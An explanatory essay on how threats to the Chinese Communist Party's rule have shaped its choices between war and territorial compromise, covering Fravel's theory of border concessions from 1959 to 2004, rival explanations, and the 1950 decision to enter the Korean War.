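# Regime insecurity and the Chinese Communist Party's decisions to use force

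## How trouble at home might lead to war or to compromise abroad

Since the Chinese Communist Party took power in 1949, its leaders have fought wars in Korea, on the Indian border and in Vietnam, ambushed Soviet troops, shelled islands held by the rival Nationalist government on Taiwan, and dropped claims to land along most of China's borders. Many accounts explain these decisions partly by regime insecurity, which is leaders' belief that threats from inside the country (revolt, mass protest, economic collapse, elite rivals) endanger their system of rule. Researchers disagree about how much it mattered and whether it pushes leaders towards war or compromise.

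The events of 1962 fit either view. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialization and collective farming, had ended in a famine that killed between 20 and 30 million people. That spring, more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled to the Soviet Union from Xinjiang, China's far north-western region. Beijing then opened border talks with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan, after rebuffing all three in earlier years. By December it had draft or final agreements that gave North Korea most of the disputed Changbai mountain area, conceded roughly 12,000 square kilometres to Mongolia and transferred 1,942 to Pakistan. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, who reconstructed these settlements in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), attributes them to the party's weakness at home. Yet in October, during these talks, China launched a large offensive against India.

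### Who decides

Very few people make such choices. The paramount leader is the person who makes the party's final decisions, whatever his formal titles. Mao held this position until his death in 1976, then Deng Xiaoping, and Xi Jinping has held it since 2012. Below him are the Politburo, which has some two dozen senior officials at full strength, and its inner group, the Politburo Standing Committee. The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the armed forces.

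The same party leaders decide on both war and compromise. In January 1960 the Standing Committee, at a ten-day working meeting in Hangzhou, agreed to settle the border with India through concessions on both sides. In 1962 a general on the staff reported to the CMC that only fighting would stop India's advances, and Mao gave his reasons for war to an enlarged meeting of the Politburo. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) reconstructs that sequence from memoirs and Chinese military histories. Outsiders have little access to the archives, so evidence about motives often comes from what participants chose to recall, or party publishers chose to print, decades later.

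The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which brought the Chinese Communist Party to power in the civil war, belongs to the party and not to the Chinese state. Political commissars serve beside its commanders to keep units loyal. Many scholars see a tacit bargain in which the army gives the party its loyalty and the party gives it considerable freedom in military matters. Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (2026), argues that Xi may have ended that bargain. Xi already claimed the right to make every military decision under the Central Military Commission (CMC) Chairman Responsibility System, but for years he respected the army's own customs of promotion. Then he began removing senior commanders in large numbers. *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 100 senior officers purged or missing since 2022.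 By October 2026 the CMC, which once had seven members, consisted of Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

The party relies on the PLA both to fight abroad and to keep it in power at home, as the PLA did in 1989 when it suppressed the Tiananmen protests. A leader who doubts the army's loyalty has a regime security problem even if no foreign state threatens him.

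### Threats to the party and threats to the country

A national security threat here means a danger to China's territory, independence or power that would exist whoever governed the country. Any government in Beijing would have worried about Soviet divisions massing on the northern border, but not every government would have worried about crowds asking for political reform. The party calls the safety of its leadership and of the socialist system "political security", as distinct from the defence of territory.

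External security and regime security can move in opposite directions. The Soviet Union's decline and breakup removed China's most dangerous neighbour and made its land borders much safer. But Fravel points out that China's leaders felt less secure in those years than they had for a long time, because of Tiananmen, Western sanctions and the fall of one communist government after another.

Sometimes a single event threatens both the country and the party. China could lose land to a revolt in a border region such as Tibet, which any government would resist, but the revolt would also challenge the party's rule. Unification with Taiwan is a national aim, but the party has also staked its legitimacy on achieving it. In early 1962 the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek was mobilizing troops on Taiwan in the hope of overthrowing the party while the mainland was in crisis. In such cases, proof that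 leaders were alarmed does little to show whether they were acting to protect the country or the party. To tell, one has to look at what exactly they feared and how they chose to respond.

### Five links from insecurity to foreign policy

**Diversion.** A diversionary war is a conflict that leaders start mainly to rally the public or distract it from troubles at home. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), review three reasons why this might pay. Leaders can blame a foreign enemy for their own failures. A foreign threat can also make people feel their nationality more keenly and close ranks behind the government, the "rally round the flag". And a leader who is about to fall has little left to lose. Suppose he expects three more months in office if he keeps the peace, while war would bring either immediate removal or, if he won, three more years. A one-in-ten chance of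 victory is then worth 3.6 months on average, so he gambles. (The sum comes out differently if defeat also means prison or execution.)

If leaders were using war to distract the public from trouble at home, the fighting should start when discontent is near its worst, even if the target has done nothing new. Leaders would promote the conflict loudly in propaganda, and in private they would talk more about the public mood than about the border. They would also need a suitable opponent. In *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War*, Fravel (2023) doubts that China has ever had much use for one, partly because the party controls protest and the press so tightly. His examples show why a suitable opponent is hard to find. Seizing a reef from the Philippines would do little to impress the Chinese public, who would expect to win. Taking Taiwan would impress them, but a failed invasion could bring the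 government down.

Chiozza and Goemans tested whether leaders at greater risk of losing office start more crises, using yearly data on 1,505 leaders in 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. Because crises also affect who stays in office, a plain correlation would mix up the two effects. They therefore first estimated each leader's risk of losing office from facts that should not directly affect war, such as the leader's age and the usual length of tenure in that country. Leaders with a low estimated risk were roughly three times as likely to start a crisis as those with a high risk, although the chance was small for everyone, averaging about 1% a year. Leaders also did not gain from a rally in public support, since their chance of losing office rose with the risk of a crisis.

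That is fairly strong evidence against diversion as a general habit of governments, but it applies less well to China. The study is about leaders losing their posts, and a Chinese leader can be safe in his post while fearing for the whole system. In a later book, Chiozza and Goemans themselves argued that the way leaders are removed matters. Leaders who expect to leave through a competitive election, which no Chinese leader faces, have much to lose from a conflict and little to gain. The reverse is true for leaders who fear a coup or a revolution.

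**Domestic mobilization** is the use of tension abroad to make it easier to demand that the public work harder or consume less for a costly policy. Leaders have already chosen the policy and are trying to carry it out, not to save themselves. A crisis can help them do this, but a large war would use up the resources the policy needs. If this explains a crisis, the record should show that the policy came first and that the crisis followed the campaign's calendar, whether or not anyone was protesting. It should also show that leaders kept the fighting limited and tied it to output or recruitment in speeches and internal directives. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued that mobilization explains Mao's shelling of the offshore islands in 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward. Fravel accepts this as an explanation of the timing, but not of why Mao was considering force in the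 first place.

**Elite consolidation.** The audience here is a few hundred people at the top of the party and the army. War gives a leader grounds to centralize command, reassign officers and treat critics as disloyal. Evidence for this link would be a leader with real rivals who presses for force despite his colleagues' doubts or bypasses the usual decision-making bodies, and whose appointments and purges during or just after the fighting hurt those rivals. Public opinion would matter little. Chiozza and Goemans's later argument about forcible removal gives this link some support, since a coup is the kind of exit a Chinese leader has most reason to fear.

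Insecurity may also give a leader a strong reason to avoid war, because war gives generals more power. A leader who distrusts them may prefer to purge them first, which makes a big war harder to fight. Saunders expects Xi's purges to reduce the PLA's readiness for an operation as large as an invasion of Taiwan, with much less effect on smaller ones. A purge followed by years without war would be poor evidence that insecurity leads to war, even if the leader was plainly insecure.

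Chinese analysts use the phrase *neiyou waihuan*, "internal troubles, external aggression", for the period from the mid-nineteenth century when foreign powers took land and privileges from a Qing dynasty busy with disorder at home. Fravel thinks the memory of this period still shapes how the party's leaders read events. In his account, when there is trouble at home and a foreign state does something that might look minor in a calmer year, such as setting up a border post, leaders conclude that the state is taking advantage of the trouble and will go further if they don't respond. They then use force to correct the impression that China is weak.

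Unlike diversion, this requires a provocation by another state, or at least a move that leaders see as one. If this is what happened, internal discussions should link the foreign move to the domestic trouble. Leaders should use force against the state that made the move, probably after warnings or offers of talks, and they can stop once they believe they have made their point. They may well publicize the fighting, but its intended audience is the foreign government.

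**Concessions in return for help.** The last link leads to compromise rather than war. Steven David, writing in 1991 about alliances in the developing world, argued that leaders "omnibalance": they counter whichever threat is most pressing, foreign or domestic, and may appease one to counter the other. Fravel applied the idea to disputed land. He argues that in most years a leader does best to delay, keeping the claim alive without acting on it, because conceding land can lose support at home and fighting does more harm still. But an open claim also spoils relations with the neighbour, which matters more when a crisis at home makes the leader need the neighbour's help.

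The help a neighbour can offer depends on the kind of unrest. During a revolt near the border, it can close the frontier, refuse the rebels shelter, hand over their leaders or promise not to intervene. During unrest in the cities, it can provide trade or keep the border quiet, which frees money and troops for use elsewhere. It can also recognize the regime's authority, which makes it harder for opponents to challenge the regime. Exchanging land for help does not suit every territorial dispute. Giving up Taiwan would damage the party more than any neighbour's help could repair, and concessions over tiny uninhabited islands far out at sea would bring little useful help.

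The main sign that unrest at home is driving compromise abroad is that a government, after refusing to talk, offers to compromise soon after the unrest begins. The first offers should go to neighbours who border the troubled region or can otherwise help relieve the pressure, and the agreements, or the diplomacy around them, should include that help. In calm years the offers should stop. Fravel finds this pattern in most of China's border settlements.

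Together, the last two links make China's 1962 attack on India less puzzling, since India had turned down a compromise in 1960 and was setting up new posts in disputed territory. But a theory in which insecurity can lead to either concessions or attacks can fit almost any outcome. It gives a definite prediction only if one can tell beforehand which to expect. The best guide is probably whether the neighbour was willing to deal or seemed to be exploiting China's troubles.

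### The rival explanation: a weakening claim

Fravel's own explanation of why China fights over territory does not require a threat at home. In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, he argues that a state becomes more likely to use force when its claim strength declines. Claim strength is a state's bargaining power in a particular dispute. It depends on how much of the contested land the state already holds and how well it can project military force over all of it, including the parts it does not hold. That ability is judged by the local military balance rather than the size of the whole army. A state that holds little of the land and can project little force over it has a weak claim, and its leaders have reason to be pessimistic about what diplomacy will bring them.

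Either component can weaken. The opponent may occupy empty ground, move in troops, fortify its positions or acquire new weapons. Political steps can matter too, such as building a road, holding an election in the disputed area or declaring it part of a province. Even if the opponent regards all of this as defensive, the other claimant still sees itself as losing.

According to the theory of preventive war, leaders may fight now because they expect to be in a worse position later. In a hypothetical case, a state has an even chance of taking a piece of land by force today but will have only a one in five chance in a few years, and its losses from war would equal a tenth of the land's value. Fighting now is worth 0.5 minus 0.1, or 0.4 of the land's value. If the state waits, any later settlement will tend to reflect the new balance of power and bring it closer to 0.2. A bargain today could in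 principle leave both sides better off than war, but the rising side would have to promise not to use its new strength later, and the declining side has little reason to believe that promise. A state that cannot take the land may also strike to show that it will not give up its claim, in the hope that the opponent stops.

If this account is right, China should use force after an opponent gains in a dispute, whether or not it faces turmoil at home. Turmoil should not lead it to attack where its claim is steady. States whose claims are already weak should react most sharply to a further loss.

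This explanation is fairly easy to tell apart from diversion, at least where the record is good, but much harder to tell apart from showing resolve out of weakness, because both begin with a move by the opponent. Fravel combines the two. He argues that trouble at home makes leaders more sensitive to a loss already under way, but does not give them a separate reason to attack. In his account, leaders under strain assume the worst about the other side's intentions, doubt that they could cope with more pressure later, and worry that a feeble response would itself set off unrest. The most informative cases are therefore those where China's position was slipping while the country was calm, or where the country was in turmoil while its claims were secure.

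## Border concessions in times of unrest, 1959–2004

By 2005 the People's Republic had been a party to 23 territorial disputes. In 17 of them its leaders had offered to compromise by dividing the contested land or dropping a claim, and they usually accepted less than half of the land. Fravel used party histories, memoirs and local records to date these offers, and compared the dates with events inside China. The offers cluster around revolts, a famine and the protests of 1989, with few in between.

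### Why the offers came on the land borders

Fravel sorts the disputes into three classes. Sixteen were frontier disputes, over land borders near regions where ethnic minorities live. Three were homeland disputes, over Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, and four were offshore disputes, over groups of small islands. China's leaders offered a compromise at least once in every frontier dispute, once offshore, and never over the homeland. (Britain and Portugal agreed in the 1980s to hand back Hong Kong and Macao without any Chinese concession of land.)

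Fravel attributes this to the party's weak rule in the periphery. Han Chinese, the ethnic majority, make up more than 90% of the population but live mostly on about 40% of the land. The party took over a working system of provincial government there in 1949, and it had plenty of local officials because it had fought most of the civil war there. Earlier dynasties had governed Tibet, Xinjiang and the rest of the periphery through local rulers, so the party inherited no direct administration in those regions and had few officials from the minorities. Many people in these regions had closer ties with the countries across the border than with the rest of China, so a neighbouring country could do a great deal to help or hinder a revolt.

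Concessions were also less risky on land than at sea. China's army was stronger than those of most of its neighbours, so giving up land was unlikely to look like weakness. Its navy had little power, and a maritime concession could easily have looked like a retreat. Claims to uninhabited islands also took so little effort to maintain that leaders had no reason to settle them quickly.

The table gives the main frontier offers, using Fravel's figures.

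| Trouble in China | Neighbour | Agreement | Disputed area (km²) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan revolt | Burma | 1960 | 1,909 | 18% |
| | Nepal | 1960 | 2,476 | 6% |
| | India | none | 125,000 | 26% (offer) |
| Famine and Xinjiang unrest | North Korea | 1962 | 1,165 | 40% of a crater lake |
| | Mongolia | 1962 | 16,808 | 29% |
| | Pakistan | 1963 | 8,806 | 60%, but ceded 1,942 km² |
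| | Afghanistan | 1963 | about 7,381 | none |
| After Tiananmen | Soviet Union (east) | 1991 | about 1,000 | 52% |
| | Laos | 1991 | 18 | 50% |
| | Vietnam | 1999 | 227 | 50% |
| Xinjiang unrest | Kazakhstan | 1994–98 | 2,420 | 22% |
| | Kyrgyzstan | 1996–99 | 3,656 | 32% |
| | Tajikistan | 1999–2002 | 28,430 | 4% of the Pamirs, half of other areas |

### The Tibetan revolt and the offers of 1960

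The PLA occupied Tibet in 1951, but the party at first ruled through the Dalai Lama and the existing Tibetan institutions. In the mid-1950s armed uprisings began in Kham, an ethnically Tibetan region of Sichuan province, and spread into Tibet itself. At the height of the revolt, in late 1958 and early 1959, perhaps more than 50,000 rebels controlled most of Tibet outside Lhasa, Shigatse and the main highways. Figures in Chinese sources range from 23,000 to 87,000. Tibet's southern border was almost undefended.

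Until then Beijing had shown little interest in settling that border. In 1954 Premier Zhou Enlai and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, discussed it briefly and agreed to set it aside. Nepal asked for talks in 1956 without success. Talks with Burma stalled in early 1957 because China would not accept Burmese demands about four areas.

On 25 August 1959 Chinese units chasing rebels southwards ran into Indian troops at Longju, and the two sides fought. Two weeks later Mao called a meeting of the Politburo, which agreed to seek a negotiated settlement of the whole Indian border. Zhou wrote to Burma's prime minister, Ne Win, on 24 September, and on 9 October told a visiting Nepalese minister that China was ready to talk. At Hangzhou in January 1960, the Standing Committee approved concessions to India and called for quick settlements with Burma and Nepal.

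The settlement with Nepal is the clearest example of China trading land for help. The two governments disputed 2,476 square kilometres, not counting Mount Everest. China received 6% of that area, about 150 square kilometres, and half of the mountain. Nepal kept most of the grazing land and the passes. In return, Nepal signed agreements to regulate movement across the border and increase trade, and allowed Chinese troops to carry out limited operations against Tibetan rebels in its territory. Because China was trying to crush the Tibetan revolt, it had good reason to value that permission more than the land it gave up.

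In its border settlement with Burma, China accepted about 340 of 1,909 disputed square kilometres and conceded many of the demands it had refused in 1957. Burma kept a strategic highway and a salt mine. It also let the PLA operate on its territory against remnants of the Nationalist army who had been raiding Yunnan province. This helped the party against an enemy, but it had little to do with the revolt in Tibet.

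India was the most important case. In *China's Policy of Conciliation and Reduction (Sanhe Yishao)*, Hyer (2017) uses the Indian minutes to trace the April 1960 talks in Delhi. Zhou proposed that each side keep what it held. China would accept Indian control of some 84,000 square kilometres in the east, up to the McMahon Line, which British officials had drawn in 1914 and no Chinese government had ratified. India would accept Chinese control of the Aksai Chin plateau in the west, 38,000 square kilometres crossed by China's road between Xinjiang and Tibet. By these figures, China would have kept about 31% of the combined area, slightly more than Fravel estimated.

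Nehru refused. He argued that history and British-era documents had already fixed the boundary, so China needed only to correct its maps. Seven meetings between the two men changed nothing, and neither did 47 between their officials later that year.

Fravel thinks China would probably not have entered negotiations with any of these three states without the revolt. He has some direct evidence in General Staff regulations from May 1960, which stated that quickly stabilizing the south-western border region required calm both inside and outside it. But Hyer quotes a Chinese paper prepared for the Delhi talks that fits this view less well: "we are prepared to delay, and moreover, there is advantage in delaying". If the revolt had made an open dispute so damaging, Zhou's advisers should not have thought that. They may only have been preparing themselves for a failure they expected, and Zhou did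 press Nehru hard for a deal. Still, the paper suggests that Beijing wanted a settlement with India but was not desperate for one.

### Famine and flight, 1962

By early 1962, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward had put the party in much wider trouble. Grain output in 1960 was about three-quarters of its 1958 level, and the economy shrank by 27% in 1961. The leadership decided to move 25 million people out of the cities, which Fravel presumes was partly to prevent unrest there.

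In spring 1962, people fled Xinjiang for the Soviet Union. (Fravel's article misdates this to 1960 in one place.) China had eight frontier posts and 110 soldiers along the entire border between them. Its leaders publicly blamed Moscow, and they believed that Soviet officials were handing out false identity papers and encouraging people to leave. *Laying Blame for Flight and Fight* (Kraus 2019), which draws on Chinese and Russian-language archives, shows that they also recognized domestic causes, including severe shortages in northern Xinjiang. This supports Fravel's account, because leaders who blamed only Soviet agents would have seen the flight as an external threat rather than as domestic unrest.

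The dates fit his account less well. On 28 February, before the flight in April and May, Beijing agreed to consider border talks with Pakistan. It approached Mongolia on 13 April. The famine could explain both moves, but the trouble in Xinjiang can hardly explain the first. Hyer has another explanation for the Pakistan talks. In July 1961 India's ambassador had warned that India would have to regard a Chinese settlement with Pakistan as hostile, and Beijing held off until a deal with India looked out of reach. When it negotiated with Pakistan, it insisted that the agreement be provisional until India and Pakistan settled Kashmir's future.

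Accounts also differ on whether China or North Korea first sought a border settlement. Fravel's interviews in Beijing indicated that China pushed for talks. Shen and Xia, in *Contested border*, draw on archives in China and Taiwan and on documents released in South Korea, and find that Pyongyang saw China's difficulties at home and abroad as an opportunity and proposed a settlement. The treaty took only six months. If Shen and Xia are right, China's weakness still led to concessions, but because North Korea took advantage of it rather than because Beijing offered land in exchange for help.

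In 1963 China reached a treaty with Afghanistan and took none of the disputed Wakhan corridor. Fravel describes no side agreements from this round comparable to Nepal's permission to pursue rebels. China mostly gained calmer borders and an example to show Moscow. After the 1962 flight from Xinjiang, China expelled all Soviet diplomats from the region, according to the Digital Archive's *The Yi-ta Incident, 1962*. But in April 1963 it proposed border talks with Moscow, which began the following February.

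Those talks went further than outsiders knew at the time. Negotiators agreed in principle to divide the islands in the eastern border rivers along the main channel, which would have given China 52% of roughly 1,000 square kilometres. But in July 1964 Mao told Japanese visitors that China had yet to settle its account for land lost to the tsars. He soon claimed he was only "firing empty cannons", but Soviet leaders concluded that he wanted the land back. The two sides had planned to resume on 15 October, but Nikita Khrushchev fell from power the day before, and the talks did not restart.

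### After Tiananmen

China's leaders offered no new border compromises between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s. They began to compromise again after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, when the party was isolated abroad. Deng wanted stability at home and continued economic reform, which required trade, investment and peaceful borders.

The most important settlement was with the Soviet Union, which made the first concession. In 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the main-channel principle, which returned the two sides to the terms of 1964. China had insisted on settling the eastern and western parts of the border together, but after Tiananmen it agreed to settle them separately, and the talks sped up in 1990. The resulting agreement gave China about 52% of the disputed land in the east. The protests may therefore explain the timing of the agreement, but not why one was possible.

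China also opened talks with Laos in 1990 and Vietnam in 1991, and divided the disputed land evenly with each. In exchange it got normal relations with fellow socialist governments and more trade across the border. The settlement with Vietnam took until 1999, partly because the two countries had fought a war in 1979 and some people in both opposed any concession. The PLA reportedly pulled its members out of the joint working group in protest.

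An even split is a much smaller concession than those China made to Nepal or Mongolia, and the terms would be unsurprising even without Tiananmen. The evidence for regime insecurity in this case is the timing and Deng's reasons for wanting better relations with China's neighbours, and it is weaker than the evidence from Tibet.

### Xinjiang and the new states of Central Asia

The Soviet Union's collapse gave China weak new neighbours in place of a superpower. China claimed more than 34,000 square kilometres of land from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, none of which could have put up much resistance, so a government interested only in land would have pressed those claims.

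China was also facing demonstrations, bombings, assassinations and armed clashes in Xinjiang, as Uighurs and other minorities turned against its rule. The unrest was small compared with the Tibetan revolt, but it came soon after Tiananmen, and Uighur activists had bases and sympathizers across the border. Beijing opened talks with Kazakhstan within a year of the Soviet collapse. It received about 22% of the land it disputed with Kazakhstan, 32% with Kyrgyzstan, and only about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed in Tajikistan's Pamir mountains.

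The help China received is unusually well documented. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China, dissolved political parties, closed newspapers and arrested suspected militants. Kyrgyzstan's president promised that nobody would use its territory against China. A leaked 1996 Central Committee document on Xinjiang told officials to secure the border and to use diplomacy to get the neighbours to restrain separatists. This is close to what Fravel's theory predicts. The party was worried about a revolt, its internal instructions linked that worry to diplomacy, and the neighbours did as it asked. It is harder to know whether they would have refused without China's territorial concessions, since small states beside China had other reasons to cooperate.

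The size of the concession may also overstate what China gave up. Fravel learned from interviews in Beijing that before the Soviet collapse China had considered giving up the Pamirs in exchange for a single river island, Heixiazi. If so, the largest concession of the 1990s involved a claim that Beijing was willing to trade away before the unrest. Without the Pamirs, the land that China conceded to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan comes to roughly 4,400 square kilometres. Percentages throughout Fravel's table have the same problem because they measure what China gave up against what it had claimed, so a government can look generous by dropping a claim it never expected to win.

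### Pressure from outside

Hyer attributes the settlements of the early 1960s mainly to China's international position. The alliance with Moscow was breaking up, relations with India were deteriorating, and the United States was becoming more involved in Laos. Foreign Minister Chen Yi told an Indian minister in April 1960 that China already faced the Americans and Japan to its east and would be stupid to create tension with India to its west. Wang Jiaxiang, who ran the party's International Liaison Department, developed a programme of "three conciliations and one reduction", under which China would seek better relations with the Soviet Union, the United States and "reactionary" neighbours such as India, and give less support to revolutionaries abroad.

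In 2005, Fravel considered and rejected a related explanation, that China settled its borders to balance against a foreign rival, for several reasons. China made its first offers in late 1959 and early 1960, when relations with Moscow were strained but still cordial. After the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in July 1960, China did not rush to settle with the states along the Soviet border, and that year it turned down both Mongolia and North Korea. Pakistan belonged to an anti-communist alliance and could not help China against Moscow. China then negotiated seriously with the Soviet Union itself, which fits the balancing explanation least well.

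These objections are strong against the idea that China was collecting allies against one enemy, but much weaker against Hyer's version, in which China wanted fewer quarrels with everyone. Still, Hyer's own evidence shows how hard it is to separate foreign from domestic motives. Wang wanted calmer borders partly so that the government could concentrate on the economy. Fravel's evidence of regime insecurity includes a January 1962 letter in which three foreign policy advisers made the same connection.

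Such documents can be read either way, because a famine weakens the country as well as the party. Any government in Beijing with tens of millions dead and a shrinking economy would have wanted quiet borders, so advice to relax tensions during the crisis does not show that the leaders feared for their own rule. The Tibetan case is better evidence of such fear, because Nepal helped China directly against people fighting the party's rule. But any Chinese government that wanted to keep Tibet might have made the same bargain.

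Indian officials suspected that China was being generous to its smaller neighbours to isolate India. Fravel accepts that Beijing hoped the agreements with Burma and Nepal would put pressure on Nehru, but Hyer doubts that this was the main purpose. In June 1960 Chinese troops fired on a Nepalese patrol in the Mustang area and killed a soldier, and Nepal's alarmed government turned to India. Some writers have seen the incident as deliberate pressure on Nepal, but it was unlikely to make India look unreasonable, and Beijing quickly accepted responsibility.

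Newer archival work raises a different problem for Fravel, because it shows that Chinese officials were planning to settle the borders before the revolt in Tibet reached its height. Shen and Lovell (2015), in *Undesired Outcomes*, trace the policy to 1956 and 1957, when Zhou proposed to deal with Burma first and the other borders over the following five to ten years. In July 1958 a new Borders Committee drew up a timetable for settling with Mongolia that year, with the Soviet Union, Vietnam and North Korea in 1959, and with Burma and India within two or three years. Shen and Lovell conclude that the main aims were to weaken American encirclement and improve relations with the neighbours. Hyer similarly dates a decision to pursue settlements to January 1959, two months before fighting broke out in Lhasa.

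So the revolt cannot have given Beijing the idea of settling its borders. It could still have made Beijing more willing to concede territory and more eager to settle quickly. Zhou's guidelines of 1956 and 1957 ruled out giving up any territory, but China gave up a good deal in the agreements of 1960. Beijing also failed to keep to its timetable when there was no crisis. Its plan to settle with Mongolia in 1958 came to nothing, and it refused Mongolia's request for talks in 1960, then pressed for talks itself two years later.

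Rebels already controlled much of Tibet by January 1959, so that date weakens the link between unrest and concessions less than it appears to. The same is true of Zhou's statement to Nehru, during his 1956–57 visit, that China should accept the McMahon Line as an accomplished fact. Zhou said this well before the revolt peaked, but Shen and Lovell attribute it partly to a wish to stabilize Tibet, where Beijing hoped for Indian help.

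The 1990s are a better test, since the military threat from the north had disappeared while unrest inside China had grown. In *The Pragmatic Dragon* (2015), Hyer argues that China valued stable boundaries and good relations more than regaining land in this period too. Fravel answers the narrower claim that Beijing was trying to keep the Americans out of Central Asia. China signed many of the agreements before Washington took much interest in Caspian oil, and all but one before US troops arrived in the region in force in late 2001. Hyer's general point about stable boundaries is harder to refute but predicts less, since China would also have benefited from a stable boundary with Mongolia in 1957 or Pakistan in 1959 and turned down both opportunities.

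### Offers without unrest, and unrest without offers

Fravel himself counts three compromises that regime insecurity does not explain. In 1956, after a clash between border patrols, China offered to exchange some land with Burma to prevent another. In 1957 Mao gave White Dragon Tail Island, in the Gulf of Tonkin, to North Vietnam to help it against the United States. In 2004 China and Russia divided Heixiazi and another river island evenly, probably because Beijing wanted closer ties with Moscow. These cases show that foreign policy aims alone can lead China to compromise.

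The Cultural Revolution is a more serious problem for the theory. From 1966 to 1969, Mao's campaign against his own party's establishment threw China into chaos, but no offers of border concessions followed. Fravel replies that the leaders created the disorder deliberately, so it did not begin as a threat from society, and that the foreign ministry barely functioned for a time. Both points are fair, but they narrow the theory considerably, to the claim that turmoil leads to concessions only if leaders feel threatened by it and still have a government capable of negotiating.

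Taiwan may also be an exception. Hyer reports that Wang Bingnan, who represented China in the Warsaw talks with the Americans, recalled in his memoirs that Beijing was willing to compromise on the issue after the Great Leap. Fravel records no territorial offer, and a diplomat's later recollection is weak evidence that Beijing was close to making one.

Six of the 23 disputes were still open in 2005: Taiwan, the Paracel, Spratly and Senkaku islands, and the borders with India and Bhutan. Insecurity had never led China to make a territorial offer over Taiwan or the three island groups. Fravel expected insecurity to matter less than before in the disputes with India and Bhutan, because the Chinese state had become much stronger in its border regions and needed less help from its neighbours to control them.

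## Korea in 1950 and the Taiwan Strait in 1954 and 1958

The People's Republic was one year old when Mao sent troops into Korea in October 1950. Land reform had not yet reached much of the country, the economy had not recovered from the civil war, and the Nationalists still held Taiwan. *Could Beijing Risk a Diversionary War Against Taiwan?* (Heath 2023) cites Korea as a Chinese precedent for an internally troubled government fighting a major war. It is harder to establish whether the trouble at home influenced the decision.

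North Korea had invaded the South that June. President Harry Truman sent American forces to defend the South under the United Nations flag. He also put the US Seventh Fleet in the Taiwan Strait, so Beijing postponed its planned assault on Taiwan. In mid-September an American landing at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front, turned the war in the UN's favor. By early October UN forces were crossing the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, and heading for the Yalu river on China's border. The main Chinese force, which Beijing called volunteers, began crossing the Yalu on the evening of 19 October.

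### Korea: the border or the revolution

Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) gave the explanation that most scholars accepted for a generation. Whiting worked from Western intelligence and the Chinese press. In his account, Beijing took no direct part in planning the North Korean attack, hoped for a political settlement until late August, and started military preparations only when that hope failed. It then warned Washington not to cross the 38th parallel, and went to war because American troops near the border threatened China's security. The party's hold on power has little part in this explanation.

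Chen (1994), in *China's Road to the Korean War*, used Chinese documents and memoirs that Whiting had lacked, and dated China's steps toward intervention earlier than Whiting had. The Central Military Commission set up the Northeast Border Defense Army in early July, two weeks after the war broke out. In mid-July the party began a nationwide campaign to "resist America and assist Korea". By early August, more than a month before Inchon, Mao was already inclined to intervene.

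These dates do more damage to Whiting's chronology than to his explanation, since a government afraid for its border would also prepare early. Mao's war aims are better evidence for Chen. In a telegram to Stalin that he drafted on 2 October, Mao proposed to destroy the American forces in Korea and drive the rest out, and he worried about what an American victory would mean for "the whole East". (A more hesitant message of the same date later turned up in Russian archives, so Mao may never have sent this one.)

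Chen explains these ambitions partly by the state of the revolution. After winning the civil war in 1949, Mao feared that his movement would lose momentum with most of its programme still ahead. He kept stressing the American threat, although he did not expect the United States to attack China soon. The Korean crisis endangered China but also gave the party a way to mobilize the country on its own terms. A victory over the world's strongest power would strengthen the party at home, restore China's standing and encourage revolutions elsewhere in Asia. Chen accepts that Mao could not let American forces reach the Yalu, but he treats defending the border as only one of several motives.

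The two accounts disagree about whether Washington could have kept China out. Some scholars who built on Whiting's work thought China would have stayed out of the war if UN forces had stopped at the parallel. Chen thinks this unlikely. On 2 October Mao told the Politburo Standing Committee that the question was "not whether or not but how fast we should send troops to Korea". Only in the early hours of the next day did Zhou Enlai warn India's ambassador that China would intervene if American forces crossed the parallel. Chen suggests that Zhou may have wanted to slow the American advance while China finished preparing, or to justify the war to the Chinese public, but he does not rule out that the warning was a sincere last attempt to avoid war.

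Yet Mao's plan of 14 October looks much like border defence. Chinese troops were to dig in north of Pyongyang and Wonsan, and would not attack if UN forces left them alone for six months. Mao had scaled back to this plan after Stalin refused to send Soviet aircraft into Korea, so the plan may show only what he thought he could manage. When the first two Chinese campaigns went well, he returned to the larger aim, and on 21 December he ordered his commander, Peng Dehuai, to cross the 38th parallel. If UN forces had halted early and stayed put, though, the autumn of 1950 might have ended in a standoff.

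### The debates of October 1950

The Politburo met on 4 and 5 October, and Mao asked its members to list the disadvantages of going to war. Most had doubts. They said the economy needed a period of peace and sending troops might cause discontent. Land reform was just beginning in many areas, and remnants of the Nationalist forces still held Taiwan and other islands. The army would face a better-armed enemy and would not control the air. Mao replied only that it would sadden him to stand by while others were in a crisis.

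Most of the Chinese leadership treated the regime's weakness as a reason to stay out of the Korean War. The CIA reasoned the same way. On 12 October, four days after Mao issued his formal order to intervene, it judged full-scale Chinese intervention unlikely, partly because a war with the United States would endanger "the regime's very existence".

Peng Dehuai drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. He told the Politburo on 5 October that intervention would give the party an opportunity to consolidate at home, not slow its consolidation. On 16 October he warned his division commanders that if China failed to help North Korea, "the reactionaries at home and abroad would be increasingly rampant" and pro-American Chinese would become more active. He added that an American occupation of all Korea would directly threaten China. Peng's speech to the commanders is probably the clearest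 evidence that fear for the regime was among the arguments for war. But these officers needed persuading, and he would have used whatever arguments he had.

Diversion explains very little of China's decision to enter the Korean War. In his draft telegram, Mao wrote that the war might cause dissatisfaction among the "national bourgeoisie" and other groups, especially if it ended in stalemate. As the troops crossed the Yalu, he ordered the press to keep quiet, under the rule "only act and not talk". He wanted to surprise the UN forces, but secrecy would also have made it hard to use the war to distract the public. Several of his commanders wanted to wait until spring, partly because political mobilization for the war was far from complete.

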